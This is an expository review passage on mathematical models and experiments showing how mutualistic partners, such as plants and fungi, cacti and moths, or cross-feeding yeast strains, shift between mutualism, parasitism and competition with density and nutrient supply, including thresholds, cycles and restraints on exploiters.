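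The same pair of species may change smoothly in one direction and suddenly in the other. Dulay, Soriano and Amarasekare, in *A framework for predicting the dynamics of plant-mycorrhizal interactions*, modelled a plant, a fungus on its roots and the nutrient in the soil. The fungus grows only by consuming carbon from the plant, and at equilibrium its growth balances its losses. In their equations, this happens at one plant biomass, however rich the soil is. Richer soil increases the amount of fungus and the biomass the plant would reach alone, but not the plant's biomass when the fungus is present.

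With a nutrient supply of 0.8 and other values from the ranges that Dulay and colleagues used, the plant has a biomass of 20.5 with the fungus and would have 18.7 without it, so the fungus is a mutualist by the long-term test. If the supply rises to 1.0, the plant still has 20.5 with the fungus but would have 26.1 without it, so the fungus is now a parasite by the same test.

Poorer soil can have a more abrupt effect. Dulay and colleagues found that when the plant does better with the fungus than alone, there is a second, unstable equilibrium with less fungus. The fungus must start above this threshold to establish itself. As the nutrient supply falls, the stable equilibrium and the threshold can meet in a fold bifurcation, and the fungus then disappears suddenly.

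## Thresholds and cycles that hold across many models

Two formulas for how much consumers take from a rare supplier can fit the same survey data, yet one predicts a sudden collapse and the other a gradual decline. Other results do not depend on the choice of formula. Hale and Valdovinos compared two-species models from about 90 years of work on mutualism and found that they tend to share two features: a stable state in which both species are common, and a threshold beyond which the partnership collapses. Both features appear when benefits saturate, whatever causes the saturation. A population may cross the threshold because it is too sparse, because its partner is too sparse to support it, or because its partner is dense enough to overexploit it.

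Mian and colleagues proved results without choosing specific formulas for the growth rates. They write the per-capita growth rates of M1 and M2 as functions f(M1, M2) and g(M1, M2), restrict only the general shape of these functions, and let each species' effect on the other change sign with density. Ruiz Herrera (2025), in *Interaction outcomes in mutualism-antagonism continua*, also studied interactions that shift with density, emphasizing the ratio of benefits to costs.

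### Saddle points alternate with other equilibria

The first theorem concerns the equilibria along a species' zero-growth line. Every second one is a saddle point. Two stable states on the same line therefore always have a saddle between them, which usually marks a threshold between two fates. The theorem needs four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Apart from the axes, each species has one unbroken zero-growth line | A species that grows at low densities, shrinks at intermediate ones and grows again in a separate region |
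| H2 | The species grows on one side of its line and shrinks on the other | A line where growth falls to zero and then recovers without changing sign |
| H3 | No more than two lines meet at any point, counting the axes | Coincidences, such as a zero-growth line that runs through the origin |
| H4 | Lines that meet also cross | Lines that only touch, as at a fold, or that run together |

Most of the models in Hale and Valdovinos's review satisfy all four conditions. Holland and DeAngelis's model of obligate partners violates H3 because it sets r to exactly zero, which puts the origin on the zero-growth line. A slightly negative r avoids the problem.

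The proof starts from a single crossing. Near it, the two lines divide the plane into four regions: both species grow, only M1 grows, both shrink, or only M2 grows. Clockwise round the crossing, the regions come either in that order or in the reverse order. In the first order, the arrows that show how the densities change make one clockwise turn over a clockwise circuit of the crossing, and the equilibrium may attract, repel or have closed paths around it. In the reverse order, the arrows make one anticlockwise turn over the same circuit, and the equilibrium is a saddle.

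At the next crossing along M1's zero-growth line, M1 still grows on the same side of the line, but M2's growth, which changed sign at the first crossing, has to change back. This reverses the order of the regions, so saddles and non-saddles alternate along the line.

The theorem extends to equilibria on the axes, except the origin. In Holland and DeAngelis's two-way example, M1's line starts at its solo density of 30, which is stable. It then passes through a saddle, a stable state where both populations have a density of 69.8, and another saddle. The one-way example has a saddle, then a stable state, then another saddle. The formulas determine where these thresholds lie, but not whether they exist.

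Two equilibria on different lines need not have a saddle between them. Each partner's solo density lies on its own line, and if the two lines never meet, no chain of equilibria connects the two densities. This happens in the Lotka–Volterra model when the partners help each other so strongly that both grow without limit.

A non-saddle equilibrium is not always stable, either. Mian and colleagues give an example in which each species helps the other at every density:

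per-capita growth rate of M1 = M2 − (M1 − 6)² − 1

per-capita growth rate of M2 = M1 − 0.25(M2 − 5)⁴ − 0.25

Solving these equations gives four equilibria along M1's line:

| M1 | M2 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 6.9 | Saddle point |
| 4.6 | 3.0 | Repels in all directions |
| 7.3 | 2.7 | Saddle point |
| 8.5 | 7.4 | Stable |

The second equilibrium repels because both species are so sparse there that each grows better when its own density rises. This is called an Allee effect, and it can arise, for example, when sparse individuals struggle to find mates. If each species instead limits itself at every density, all the non-saddle equilibria are stable, so any such model with at least two coexistence equilibria has a stable one.

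We also cannot tell from the type of equilibrium whether the partners help or harm each other. In another of Mian and colleagues' examples, the pair has a stable state at densities of about 7.9 and 4.5, where M2 helps M1 but an extra individual of M1 slows M2's growth. When three parameters are changed, the stable state is at about 5.4 and 6.3, and each species helps the other.

### When lasting cycles are impossible

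Predator and prey populations can rise and fall indefinitely. In the phase plane, this oscillation is a limit cycle, an isolated closed path. If the cycle is stable, populations that start nearby approach it.

Suppose that each species always grows faster when its partner is denser. M1 can then switch from growth to decline only while M2 is shrinking, since a growing M2 would speed up M1's growth. After that switch, both populations keep shrinking because each can recover only if the other is already growing, so they cannot cycle.

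Mian and colleagues prove a local version of this result. If both effects are positive at an equilibrium, no limit cycle can lie entirely within a surrounding region where the signs of all the effects stay fixed, though a cycle may pass through it.

They also give a test that rules out cycles: the two populations cannot cycle if each species' per-capita growth rate falls as its own density rises. Under that condition, any patch of starting points on a plot of the two densities with logarithmic axes shrinks as the populations change. A cycle would trace a closed path on this plot, and the area inside it would have to stay the same, so no cycle can exist.

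A partner can turn from helpful to harmful in the models of Hernandez and Barradas, Zhang, and Neuhauser and Fargione, but none of these models can have a limit cycle, because each species always limits itself.

Their populations can still oscillate as they approach an equilibrium, as those of the plant and its fungus may when the fungus fails the marginal test. Hale and Valdovinos list such oscillations among the possible outcomes of consumer–resource models like Holland and DeAngelis's.

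The test does not rule out lasting cycles in Holland and DeAngelis's equations, because a sparse M1 population can benefit when extra individuals share its losses. This benefit alone does not produce a cycle, and the numerical examples worked through earlier all end at an equilibrium.

### Once round a cycle

Mian and colleagues constructed a model that does cycle. M2 helps M1 when sparse and harms it when dense, M1 always helps M2, and M2 grows better at higher densities of its own kind until it becomes crowded:

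per-capita growth rate of M1 = 13.69 − 0.25(M2 − 4)² − 0.36 M1

per-capita growth rate of M2 = −9 − 0.04(M2 − 16)² + M1

An extra individual of M2 helps M1 while M2 is below 4 and harms it above that. M2's total effect on M1 stays positive up to a density of 8. M2 helps itself up to a density of 16, but it cannot live without M1. M1 alone settles at 26.9, above the level of about 19.2 that a few M2 newcomers need to multiply.

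The only equilibrium with both species present is at about 10.3 each. There, M2's positive effect on its own growth outweighs M1's self-limitation, so a small disturbance grows. The populations cannot grow without limit, because all paths from high densities lead inward, and they cannot settle at extinction, because the equilibria on the axes are saddles. A bounded path with no equilibrium to settle at must approach a cycle. This is the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which holds only in two dimensions.

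Solving the equations numerically gives a cycle that lasts about 0.46 units of time:

| M1 | M2 | What happens | Effect of an extra M2 on M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 16 | 4 → 3.2 | M1 grows; M2 still shrinks because M1 is too sparse to support it | Helpful |
| 16 → 23 | 3.2 → 4 | Both grow | Helpful |
| 23 → 28 | 4 → 7.8 | Both grow | Harmful, though M2's total effect is still positive |
| 28 → 9 | 7.8 → 16.7 | M2 grows at M1's expense | Harmful |
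| 9 → 2.7 | 16.7 → 11 | Both shrink | Harmful |
| 2.7 → 8 | 11 → 4 | M1 recovers; M2 keeps shrinking | Harmful |

By the marginal test, the two species are mutualists for only about a quarter of the cycle, and M2 exploits M1 for the rest. M1 reaches its peak while M2 is still growing, which could not happen if extra M2 individuals always helped M1.

In *Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics*, Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies argue more generally that population densities and the form of an interaction continuously affect each other. In this cycle, M2 becomes an exploiter as its population grows, and the resulting loss of M1 makes M2 sparse enough to become helpful again.

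Averaged over the cycle, M2 is a parasite, although it briefly helps M1 in the mutualistic phase, when it is sparse. M1's average density is about 12.4, less than half of what it would be without M2, and M1 exceeds its solo density less than a tenth of the time.

The cycle also depends on how strongly M2 promotes its own growth. If crowding starts to limit M2 at a density of 14 instead of 16, the equilibrium becomes stable and nearby populations spiral into it. Mian and colleagues found that populations can also cycle when one species harms its partner when sparse and helps it when dense. In that case too, one species promotes its own growth at low density.

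### Cycles from saturating gains and shared losses

Those two arrangements assume an Allee effect. Song and colleagues obtained cycles from the way two obligate partners feed. They treat benefits as an increase in reproduction and costs as an increase in deaths:

per-capita growth rate of M1 = [r + bM2/(h + M2)](1 − aM1) − cM2/(h + M1) − u

Here r is reproduction without the partner, u is the death rate, b and c set the benefit and cost, and a measures how strongly crowding limits reproduction. M2 has the same equation with the densities swapped. As in Holland and DeAngelis's model, the benefit saturates and the individuals of M1 share the loss, so an additional individual can help the others.

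Song and colleagues set a = 0.45, h = 0.5, r = 0.004 and u = 0.01. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.192, the outcome depends on the starting densities. Both species can die out, settle at a density of about 1.32 each, or enter one of two mirror-image cycles that differ in which species is usually more numerous. Equally dense populations die out if they start below about 0.01 each.

In each cycle, both species first grow from low densities. The benefit to the rarer species soon levels off near its maximum, but its losses keep rising as the other multiplies, so it starts to decline. The more numerous species grows for a while longer, then gets too little benefit from its partner and declines as well. The rarer species' losses then fall, and both recover.

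In the one-way example from Holland and DeAngelis's model, the consumer declined too late for its supplier to recover, probably because it could feed well even when the supplier was very sparse. In Song and colleagues' example, consumers feed at half their maximum rate when the partner's density is 0.5, more than a third of the steady density, so a shortage affects them much sooner. These consumers also cannot survive on anything else.

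Cycles appear only when the gap between benefit and cost is intermediate. When the cost is much lower than the benefit, the pair either settles at a steady state or dies out. As the cost rises, the densities first show oscillations that fade, then oscillations that persist. With a benefit of b = 0.5, the steady state at equal densities becomes unstable when the cost c reaches about 0.203, and the pair then either cycles or dies out. At still higher costs, it always dies out.

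Unequal benefits have less predictable effects. When the two values of b added up to 1, the only outcomes under moderate inequality were extinction or oscillations in which the species with the larger benefit was more numerous. Extreme inequality drove the species with the smaller benefit extinct, and then its partner. When the values added up to 0.1, inequality could save a pair that would otherwise die out, and the species with the smaller benefit was the more numerous of the two.

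A pair can also appear stable for a long time before it starts to oscillate. In one simulation with benefits of 0.50634 and 0.49366, both densities stayed nearly constant for about 6,000 generations, then suddenly began to cycle, although no parameter had changed. The parameters were just past a fold, where the stable state disappears, so the populations moved very slowly near the former stable state.

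### More species, chance and space

All these results are for two populations. Paths in a phase plane cannot cross, which limits how the populations can behave. With a third population, paths can pass around each other.

*Periodic oscillation and tri-stability in mutualism systems with two consumers* (2021) models the resource as a separate population that two consumers can feed on only by exchanging services with each other. The model produces cycles even though uptake is linear. As the starting densities fall, the outcome changes from a cycle to a steady state and then to extinction. Song and colleagues proved that linear benefits and costs cannot produce a stable cycle in their two-species model, so a result about pairs may not hold once the resource has its own dynamics.

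The equations also leave out chance. In Mian and colleagues' cycle, M1 falls to about a tenth of its peak and always recovers. A real population that becomes this sparse could die out in one bad season. Chance could also push a pair across a threshold that it never reaches in the equations.

Both models assume that individuals mix completely. If the populations live in separate patches, their cycles may not coincide, and migrants from one patch could restore a population that has died out in another.

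It is unclear whether mutualism causes lasting cycles in nature. Mian and colleagues know of no documented case, though they note that long surveys with precise density estimates are scarce. Song and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which populations of bacteria that protected each other oscillated. But in a short record, oscillations that will eventually die out can look like a lasting cycle.

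## What the equations leave out, and what restrains a harmful partner

Holland and DeAngelis's equations use the density of a species in place of the resource it supplies. For a hummingbird feeding on nectar, they would use the density of the plants, although the plants make nectar at their own pace. Revilla (2015), in *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms*, objects that this substitution is made without a mechanism to justify it.

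Revilla accepts such formulas as descriptions of a curve but finds them hard to interpret. A predator takes time to handle each catch, but it is not obvious what handling time would mean for a plant that "consumes" pollination.

### Flowers as a separate quantity

Revilla's alternative gives the resource its own equation. Let F be the number of open flowers. In simplified notation, each plant opens p flowers per unit of time, unused flowers wilt at rate w, and each animal uses up flowers at rate v:

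dF/dt = pM1 − wF − vFM2

Flowers come and go much faster than plants and animals do, so F soon settles where this rate is zero:

F = pM1 / (w + vM2)

In one of Revilla's examples, the number of flowers gets halfway to this level in about 0.4 units of time. A sparse animal population takes about 69 units to double, and a sparse plant population about 99.

Together the animals use vFM2 flowers. Dividing by M1 gives the number used per plant. If each used flower adds s to the plant's growth, then

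benefit per plant = svFM2/M1 = spM2 / (w/v + M2)

This is the saturating curve that Holland and DeAngelis assumed, but its parameters now have a biological meaning. The ceiling is sp because animals cannot use flowers faster than plants open them. The half-saturation density, w/v, is high if most flowers wilt before an animal arrives. The plant's "handling time" is 1/p, the average time it takes to make a new flower.

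Each animal's gain is proportional to vF, which falls as the number of animals grows because they share the same flowers. But in Holland and DeAngelis's equations, a consumer's gain depends only on the supplier's density, so at a given supplier density each consumer gains the same amount however many consumers there are.

### Whether the change of sign survives

In Revilla's model as written, partners never become harmful. Each additional animal always helps the plants, but less than the one before. Two facultative partners reach the same stable state from any starting densities, and thresholds appear only when at least one partner is obligate.

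This follows from the assumption that feeding does not damage the plant. Making flowers has a fixed cost that does not rise with the number of animals, though it can lower the plant's intrinsic growth rate, perhaps enough to make the plant an obligate partner.

Making plants' losses depend only on the flowers that animals use would not restore the change of sign. The gain and the loss would both be proportional to the number of flowers used, so whichever was larger at one density would be larger at every density. In two-way exchange, the same rule would reverse the usual pattern. M1's gain would keep rising with M2's density while M1's loss levelled off, so M2 could do net harm only when it was sparse.

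Damage that keeps growing with the number of animals does restore the change of sign. Revilla mentions butterflies that pollinate as adults and eat leaves as caterpillars, but leaves such damage out of the model because it acts on the slower time scale of the populations. Suppose each animal also lowers every plant's growth rate by 0.002. With Revilla's values for the flowers (s = 2, p = 0.02, w = 0.2, v = 0.15), the net effect is:

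| Animals | Benefit per plant | Damage per plant | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.002 | +0.015 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.008 | +0.022 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.020 | +0.015 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.040 | −0.003 |
| 40 | 0.039 | 0.080 | −0.041 |

The partner population switches from helpful to harmful at a density of about 18.7. Revilla notes that costs of this kind bend the zero-growth lines and can create alternative stable states. The switch therefore still occurs when partners damage the supplier itself, but not when they take only what it has already produced.

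### Why fruit-eaters rarely destroy plants

The same distinction may explain why Holland and DeAngelis doubt their own model's prediction that fruit-eating animals can drive plants extinct. In their one-way example, when only a few suppliers remain, 30 consumers take up to 20 per unit of time from each, but a real plant cannot lose more fruit than it grows.

Suppose that each individual of M1 can lose at most 0.3 per unit of time, slightly more than the 0.297 it loses at the stable equilibrium. The equilibrium stays at 60.1, but the threshold below it disappears. However sparse M1 becomes, its own growth and its partner's service add almost 0.9, well above the maximum loss. When the consumers' support from elsewhere rises to r₂ = 0.42, M1 stays at about 60 instead of collapsing.

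Holland and DeAngelis recommend that models of particular species specify whether the donor or the recipient controls the supply. A limit like this one, which is donor control, protects the fruiting plant because the plant can survive losing all its fruit. It protects less against a moth whose larvae eat the seeds, since the larvae can destroy every seed the moth's pollination produced.

### Competition for a partner's benefits

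Most models keep mutualists from growing without limit by adding competition for something else, such as water or nest sites. Johnson and Amarasekare (2013), in *Competition for benefits can promote the persistence of mutualistic interactions*, asked whether competition for the partner's benefits could do this alone. They modelled two obligate partners, such as a plant and its pollinator. With the handling time set to 1, the plant's per-capita growth rate is

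−u + mM2 / (1 + mM2 + kM1²)

where u is the rate at which the plant declines without its partner, m is the benefit it gets from each animal, and k is the strength of competition among plants for the animals. The animal has a mirror-image equation.

With u = 0.3 and m = 1 for both species and no competition, two equally dense populations die out if they start below 0.43 and grow forever if they start above it. With k = 1, the threshold is 0.57, and populations that start above it settle at 1.77.

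An abundant species can die out if its partner is too rare. In one of Johnson and Amarasekare's simulations, one species started at a density of 3. Both species survived if the other started at 0.05, but both died out if it started at 0.04. The rare species grew at first in both cases, but when it started at 0.04, it did not recover before the abundant one had declined too far to support it.

The stable state depends on the form of the competition term. In another version of the flower paper, Revilla (2018) shows that dividing a supply among more consumers slows growth but may not stop it, because the growing partner population also supplies more. The squared density in Johnson and Amarasekare's formula stops growth, but they assume this term without deriving it from how animals feed.

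Revilla suggests that such a term could arise if crowded consumers interfere with the supplier and reduce its production. If each plant's flower production falls to p/(1 + cM2), the plant's benefit rises to a peak and then declines as animals become more numerous. With c = 0.1 and the flower values above, the peak comes at about 3.7 animals. Beyond that, the marginal effect of extra animals on the plants' growth is negative, although the animals' net contribution is still positive.

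Johnson and Amarasekare also considered a partner that takes much more than it gives. They assumed that supplying benefits weakens a species, so they multiplied its rate of decline, u, by the ratio of benefits given to benefits received. Suppose u = 0.2 and k = 1 for both species, and the animal gains five times as much per plant (m = 5) as the plant gains per animal (m = 1). Without the added cost, the plants settle at about 6.7 and the animals at 11.5. With the added cost, the plant's u rises to 1. Its benefit always stays below 1, so the plants die out and the animals follow. Such one-sided pairs should therefore be rare, but only because both species die out.

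### How aborting fruit protects a cactus

The senita cactus drops many pollinated flowers before they become mature fruit, which kills any eggs or larvae of its partner moth inside them. Holland and colleagues attribute much of this flower loss to shortages of water and other resources, but it also keeps the moth population down.

In one version of their model, moths lay eggs at random among the flowers they pollinate. Solving its equations for different rates of abortion gives these equilibria:

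| Share of fruit aborted | Moths per flower | Flowers that yield seed | Cactus density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 16% | 321 |
| 21% | 0.50 | 18% | 378 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 17% | 355 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 8% | 107 |

When the cactus loses 30 percent of its potential fruit, it produces more seed than it would if it kept all of it, because there are fewer larvae. At 45 percent, too few moths remain to pollinate most flowers. At 50 percent or more, the moths cannot replace themselves, and both moths and cacti die out.

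Abortion matters more if the moths spread their eggs evenly, as real senita moths do. When moths lay at random, some flowers receive no eggs by chance, so some fruit survive even when moths are common. Spreading the eggs evenly removes this refuge. Holland and colleagues found that, without abortion, the two species could then coexist stably only if moths died at an exceptionally high rate. Otherwise the moths multiplied until their larvae destroyed all the fruit, and the cacti died out, followed by the moths. With 45 percent abortion, the model had a stable equilibrium with both species present.

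The cactus in this model aborts the same fraction of its fruit whether moths are rare or common. Holland and colleagues suspect that other suppliers limit their partners in similar ways. For instance, plants that house ants in hollow thorns can restrict a colony by offering little nesting space. Plants can also limit the growth of mycorrhizal fungi, though the mechanism remained poorly understood.

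### Cutting supply to a poor partner

Some hosts appear to discriminate between partners. They may use sanctions, penalising exploiters or favouring more helpful partners, which Lee (2015) describes as a prominent explanation for the survival of mutualism in *Inherent Demographic Stability in Mutualist-Resource-Exploiter Interactions*. Researchers have observed sanctions, partner selection and rewards in proportion to supply between plants and mycorrhizal fungi, according to Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability, extinction*. Earlier models suggest that such rewards stabilise the partnership if the plant directs them accurately.

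Even a small penalty can stop a cheating partner from taking over. In rich soil in Neuhauser and Fargione's model, a cheating fungus that supplied nothing could replace one that supplied phosphorus. Solving the equations shows that if the plants cut the growth the cheater gets from them by 5 percent, from b = 2 to 1.9, the cheater can no longer spread among established suppliers, while a few suppliers can spread among established cheaters and replace them. Such a small cut is enough here because the two fungi were almost evenly matched.

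The penalty benefits the plants only under some conditions. Where their solo density is 3, replacing the cheaters raises plant density from 2.20 to 2.40. On the richest soil, where both fungi are parasites, the same change slightly lowers plant density. Discriminating between partners protects the better supplier, but on that soil the plants would do best to cut off both fungi.

Some changes in supply may also be neither rewards nor punishments. Grasso and colleagues cite evidence that phosphorus may simply diffuse out of fungal threads into the fluid between root cells. They also cite work that challenges the assumption that giving carbon to a fungus is always a cost to the plant. A plant short of phosphorus may have carbon it cannot use for growth, and would then gain little by rationing it. In Grasso and colleagues' model, a partner that receives less of a nutrient sometimes grows better.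 A drop in supply is therefore weak evidence of harm unless researchers also measure growth or reproduction.

### Exploiters that ruin their own hosts

Lee showed that a mutualist can survive alongside an exploiter even if the host treats them alike. In the model, each host, such as an ant-plant, holds one partner colony at a time. Colonies send out recruits that compete for vacant hosts with equal chances of success. The exploiter produces more recruits, but its hosts survive less well or have fewer offspring.

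The mutualist and the exploiter each do relatively better when rare. When mutualists are common, their hosts produce many young plants, which the exploiter's numerous recruits can occupy. When exploiters are common, few young plants are available, but mutualists keep the long-lived hosts they already have.

In Lee's example, a host with a mutualist has a 95 percent chance of surviving each time step and produces 1.05 offspring. Each mutualist colony sends out 3 recruits, and 15 percent of colonies of either kind die. If hosts with an exploiter have only a 75 percent chance of survival, the conditions for coexistence give these limits:

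| Offspring per host with an exploiter | Recruits the exploiter needs to invade | Recruits it needs to exclude the mutualist |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.60 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.30 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.4 | 8.5 |

The more an exploiter reduces its hosts' reproduction, the more recruits it needs to drive out the mutualist. If its hosts have only 0.05 offspring each, no number of recruits is enough.

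The exploiter can also limit the growth of all three populations. The host population in this model does not limit itself, so with mutualists alone it would double at every step. With 0.15 offspring per exploited host and about 5.6 recruits per exploiter, all three populations stop growing, and ten of every eleven hosts carry the exploiter. This balance requires an exact number of recruits, which Lee considers unlikely in nature, but near that number the populations grow or decline only slowly.

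A similar mechanism can work in brief interactions such as pollination if the host population has distinct life stages. In one of Lee's simulations, the plant population grew without limit when only a pollinator was present and cycled when only a herbivore that attacked young plants was present. When both were present, all three populations stabilized. These feedbacks keep exploiters from eliminating mutualists, but they do not protect the individual hosts that exploiters occupy.

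### When giving less does not pay

Exploitation may also fail to spread because it reduces what the exploited partner can give later. Grasso and colleagues tested this in a model without sanctions or choice of partner. One plant and one fungus stay together for ten time steps. In each step, the plant gathers carbon equal to its biomass but only some of the phosphorus it needs, and the fungus does the reverse. They trade, and each then grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of.

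Suppose a plant and a fungus can each gather only 10 percent of the nutrient the other specialises in. Without trade, both grow from a biomass of 1 to about 2.6. If each gives away 45 percent of its own speciality, both reach about 80. If the plant gives only 30 percent and the fungus still gives 45, the plant at first has spare carbon but no extra phosphorus to use with it. The fungus then grows more slowly and supplies less phosphorus in later steps, so both end up smaller than if the plant had given 45 percent, the plant at about 51 and the fungus at 42.

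Grasso and colleagues let the trading strategies of the plant and the fungus evolve for up to 2,000 generations, and allowed each to take the resource its partner specialises in instead of giving its own. They repeated this for 231 combinations of how well the plant gathers phosphorus and the fungus gathers carbon, and classified each outcome by comparing growth with and without exchange. In 66 percent of the combinations, the pair had a stable strategy that benefited both. In 25 percent, no strategy was stable and one or both populations died out.

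In another 8 percent of combinations, the stable range of strategies included both mutualism and parasitism. The pair stayed within that range but moved back and forth between the two, often where one partner could gather more than 80 percent of the other nutrient by itself. No combination had an entirely parasitic stable range.

Parasitism was often temporary. Many pairs that began as parasite and host, or as competitors, evolved through a parasitic stage into stable mutualism, though others ended in extinction after this stage. Once both partners began to take from each other, each gained by damaging the other, and the damage escalated until at least one population died out.

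The 66 percent is a share of the combinations tested, not an estimate of how often mutualism is stable in nature. Some of those combinations still ended in extinction when the partners started with different strategies. Lifelong pairing is also a strong assumption, because real plants usually have several fungi and fungi several plants. A fungus that gives little can therefore benefit from a plant that other fungi supply. Grasso and colleagues acknowledge that this might destabilise mutualism or make stable parasitism more likely. The ability to leave a harmful partner, which their model also omits, might prevent some of the extinctions.

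### Which restraints depend on detecting harm

Of these restraints, only sanctions and choice of partner require a supplier to distinguish harmful partners from helpful ones and withhold supply from the harmful ones. A cactus that aborts a fixed share of its fruit withholds supply without detecting anything, and so does a tree with few hollow thorns. The remaining restraints don't require the supplier to detect or withhold anything: the limit on how fast a plant makes flowers, competition among consumers, the loss of exploited hosts, and the feedback between lifelong partners.

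Restraints that don't rely on detecting a partner's behavior can be poorly suited to that behavior. In the cactus model, aborting 45 percent of the fruit makes coexistence possible if moths spread their eggs evenly, but cuts cactus density by two-thirds if they lay them at random. A cactus that could detect how many eggs its flowers held could abort fewer fruit when moths laid at random. The feedback between plant and fungus likewise protects them only while each depends on the other's growth.

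Detecting harm, however, does little for a supplier that cannot withhold what the partner takes. A plant can make less nectar, but it cannot easily keep a caterpillar from its leaves. Starving a partner also works only to the extent that the partner depends on the supplier. Senita moths have no other host, so a cactus population that aborted enough fruit could eliminate them. A facultative partner would only fall to the density it can sustain without the supplier.

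## Experiments and field measurements

To show that a partner has turned from helpful to harmful, an experiment needs some hosts without partners. Without that comparison, it may show only that the benefit has shrunk. To test directly whether crowding causes this change, an experiment has to vary the number of partners, rather than the environment or what each partner does.

### Two yeasts that feed each other

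Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, varied the environment of two engineered strains of baker's yeast. M1 overproduces the amino acid leucine but cannot make tryptophan, while M2 overproduces tryptophan but cannot make leucine. Each strain leaks the amino acid the other needs, and the two compete for the other nutrients in the medium.

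Hoek and colleagues grew the strains separately and together. Every day they moved a tenth of each culture into fresh medium, so a strain had to grow tenfold in a day, or divide about 3.3 times, to avoid dying out. They also added some of both amino acids to the medium, with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan because yeast cells contain them in roughly that ratio. At three of these supplies, the results were:

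| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromolar) | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | Each strain dies out alone, but both persist together |
| 8 and 64 | Each persists alone, but both are denser together |
| 32 and 256 | M1 is sparser than it would be alone; M2 is about the same |

They then tried 16 supply levels, from no tryptophan or leucine to 200 micromolar tryptophan and 1,600 micromolar leucine. Increasing the supply produced seven outcomes in this order: both strains died out; each needed the other to survive; only M2 needed its partner; both could live alone but did better together; M2 did better with its partner than alone, while M1 did worse; both did worse together than alone; and M1 excluded M2.

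These classifications use the long-term test. Hoek and colleagues explain that growth rates would be useless here because, once densities have settled, every surviving strain divides 3.3 times a day regardless of its partner.

The evidence is weaker at high tryptophan supplies. Above 16 micromolar, the mixed cultures had not settled when the experiment ended after seven days, so Hoek and colleagues estimated the settled densities from how the strains were growing. The change from mutualism to parasitism occurred at lower supplies, where they measured the settled densities directly.

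### Why added food turned help into harm

Hoek and colleagues reproduced this sequence with a simple model. With their parameter values, it is

per-capita growth rate of M1 = (M2 + S)/(M2 + S + 0.12) × (1 − M1 − M2) − 0.5

per-capita growth rate of M2 = 0.925 × (2M1 + S)/(2M1 + S + 0.12) × (1 − M1 − M2) − 0.5

S is the amount of amino acids added. The first fraction in each equation is the saturating uptake formula, applied to the combined amino acid from the partner and the medium. The bracket represents competition for the other nutrients, which would limit the two strains to a total density of 1 even without dilution. The 0.5 is the loss from daily dilution. The 0.925 reflects M2 growing 7.5 percent more slowly than M1 when amino acids are plentiful. The 2 reflects the assumption that M1 contributes more to its partner than M2 does.

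Solving the equations gives these densities:

| S | M1 alone | M1 with M2 | M2 alone | M2 with M1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both die out |
| 0.09 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.13 | Mutualism, obligate for both |
| 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.16 | Mutualism, obligate for M2 |
| 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | Mutualism, facultative for both |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | M2 gains, M1 loses |
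| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Competition |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0 | M1 excludes M2 |

When S is large, M1 has nearly all the tryptophan it can use, so M2's contribution makes little difference, but each M2 cell still uses up other nutrients. The added food therefore reduces the benefit of a partner without reducing the competition, much as rich soil does in Neuhauser and Fargione's model of a plant and its fungus.

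In Holland and DeAngelis's equations, a population suffers because its partner consumes what it supplies. M2, however, uses only leucine that M1 has already leaked, and it harms M1 by competing for the rest of their food. The strains are almost genetically identical, so they compete unusually strongly. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the competition in their model, the partners remained mutualists over a wider range of supplies.

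In the marginal test, an extra cell of either strain speeds up the other's growth at S = 0.09. At S = 0.13, it slows the other's growth, even though M2 would die out without M1.

A cheater might also benefit from the added amino acids. Hoek and colleagues simulated a strain that grows faster because it makes neither amino acid. This strain took over when the supply was high but could not invade when it was intermediate. They did not test this prediction with live yeast.

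### A threshold in the laboratory

In the model, the partnership ends gradually at high supply and abruptly at low supply. As the supply S rises, M2's density falls smoothly to zero at about S = 0.73. As S falls, both strains persist until a fold at about S = 0.082, where their densities are still about 0.07 and 0.10. Any further reduction makes both die out, and a few cells of each strain can then restart the partnership only if S rises above about 0.12.

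The partnership can fail even before the fold if the strains start at too low a density. At S = 0.09, the model has a saddle point at densities of about 0.05 and 0.07, roughly half the stable densities.

To look for this threshold, Hoek and colleagues started mixed cultures at 48 combinations of total density and strain ratio. With 1 micromolar tryptophan and 8 micromolar leucine, the two strains quickly approached equal numbers. Cultures that started dense enough then grew slowly to the stable state, while those that started too sparse or too unbalanced died out.

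The yeasts die out when they are too sparse to feed each other, or when one is too rare to feed the other in time. The two obligate partners in Johnson and Amarasekare's model die out in the same way. This threshold between persistence and collapse differs from the one in Holland and DeAngelis's model, which separates coexistence from overexploitation.

The cultures also showed how a pair behaves close to each kind of failure. In the model, just above the fold, at S = 0.083, a small disturbance to the ratio of the strains halves in about 6 units of time, but one to their total density takes about 54. Close to exclusion, at S = 0.6, the total recovers in about 2 units and the ratio in about 74. The experiments matched this pattern. At the lowest of the three supplies, the ratio settled first, while at the highest, the total settled quickly and the ratio was still changing after five days.

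Hoek and colleagues suggest that ecologists could use this difference as an early warning, since measuring it does not require growing each species alone. They showed that cultures near a threshold recover in the predicted way. But they kept the supply constant in each culture and did not test whether someone watching a deteriorating culture could forecast its collapse.

### Separating help from competition

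M1's density in the mixture could have fallen because M1 received less help or because it faced more competition. Ansari and colleagues developed their method to distinguish these two causes. The method requires each species' growth rate in the mixture and a curve showing how fast that species grows alone at different food supplies.

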